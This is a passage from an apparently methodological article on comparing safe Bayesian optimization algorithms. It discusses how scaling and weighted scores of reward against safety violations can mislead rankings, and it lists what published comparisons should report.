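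Ramanujam and colleagues warn that scaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour algorithms with high rewards. The three-algorithm example shows how strong this effect can be. With performance measured by the sum of simple regrets, B has a scaled performance of 0.2 and a scaled violation of 0, while C has 1 for both. B scores higher for 56 of the 101 weights and C for the other 45, so B ranks best.

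Now add algorithm D, which tries decision 2 once and then decision 10, which is unsafe, five times. D is useless, but it raises the largest number of violations from one to five, so C's scaled violation falls from 1 to 0.2. C now wins for 80 of the 101 weights, although neither B nor C has changed.

Scaling over the efficient algorithms alone would remove D's influence, but it would also produce a tie whenever the front has only two algorithms. The safer algorithm would score 0 at every weight and the other would score 2α − 1, so each would win at half of the weights. Three of the SafeOR-Gym test cases have two algorithms on the front and a single winner, so the scaling must have included other algorithms. A fixed scale, such as the cost limit for violations and the best possible reward for performance, avoids both problems.

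A weighted score can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose three algorithms have scaled rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and scaled violations of 0, 0.5 and 1. All three are on the front. At α = 0.5 they score 0, −0.05 and 0. The first scores highest when α is lower and the third when α is higher, so the middle algorithm never scores highest. Someone who needs a reward of at least 0.3 and can accept a violation of up to 0.6 would still choose the middle algorithm.

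### For and against a single score

The best argument for a single score is that users have to choose one algorithm. A score makes the trade-off explicit, and if the experimenters fix it before seeing the results, they cannot later emphasise whichever measure favours their own method. It also gives a clear answer when violations have a known cost, as with broken drill bits.

Ramanujam and colleagues argue against a single score because reward and safety conflict, and combining them can hide the trade-off. Two algorithms can have the same score when one is safe and slow and the other is fast and often unsafe. The right weight to give violations also varies between applications. Kim and colleagues note that users may prefer an algorithm with worse results and fewer violations, and that the right balance may depend on how much harm a violation does in practice. A benchmark designer cannot know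 that for every reader.

This objection also applies to counting wins over 101 weights. The count produces a single winner by treating all the weights as equally relevant, although a clinician would have no use for most of them.

A break-even penalty is more useful when the severity of a violation is unknown, because the experimenter can report it without deciding how bad a violation is. In the example, C is better below a penalty of 1.2 per violation and B is better above it, so readers can apply their own penalty. If no gain in performance would justify a violation, as with a seizure, the safety-first rule applies.

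### What a reader needs to recompute the ranking

The most useful supplement to a published comparison is a file with one line per trial, giving the algorithm, function, starting set, random seed, round, decision, measurements and true values. SafeOpt's synthetic experiment, with 10,000 runs of 100 rounds, would need a million lines per algorithm, which is easy to store and share. From such a file, a reader could apply any stop rule, budget or price. The paper should also state:

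- the test functions, noise, safety threshold, horizon and starting sets;
- the reference optimum, and the L and ε of any reachable set;
- the settings of each algorithm and the information it received;
- for each algorithm, the number and size of violations, the round of the first violation in each run, and the regret both at that point and at the horizon;
- how stopped runs enter the averages;
- any price, weights or scaling used in a joint score.

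An algorithm's results can depend as much on the information it receives as on its design. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), the main method receives only comparisons between two trials and reports of crashes. SafeOpt, a method it is compared with, receives numerical measurements and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A ranking of these methods would be hard to interpret without these details.

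Two other papers from 2026 meet different parts of the list. Avery and colleagues state the tolerated violation rate, the horizon, the number of seeds and the safe starting decision. They plot true and potential violations with 95% confidence intervals, along with the best safe value found at different tolerances. They also show how often their method returned to the standard treatment, which helps readers judge how much those safe rounds lower the violation rate.

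A reader can therefore check the methods against the 10% limit. But the paper does not report regret, a reachable set or the round of the first violation, so a reader cannot work out from it how the ranking would change if no violations were allowed. The preprint also omits the link to its code.

Castell Blasco and Bouton provide their code, settings and simulated data. They compare their method, CoSBO, with the version of SafeOpt that handles several safety functions, using 15 simulated networks, ten starting points for each network and 60 rounds per run. For antenna tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven rounds earlier than SafeOpt, which could save a week in a live network. A random search that ignores safety, included as a reference for speed, found the optimum faster than either safe method, so a comparison based only on performance would favour it.

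The paper reports no violation counts for any of the three methods. These would be informative because both safe methods use a fixed confidence multiplier and CoSBO also relies on data from a different antenna. In an appendix, the paper quadruples the kernel's length scale and notes that this raises the risk of unsafe choices, but again it plots only the best value found. The published comparison therefore cannot support a safety ranking, although a reader could rerun the code and count the violations.
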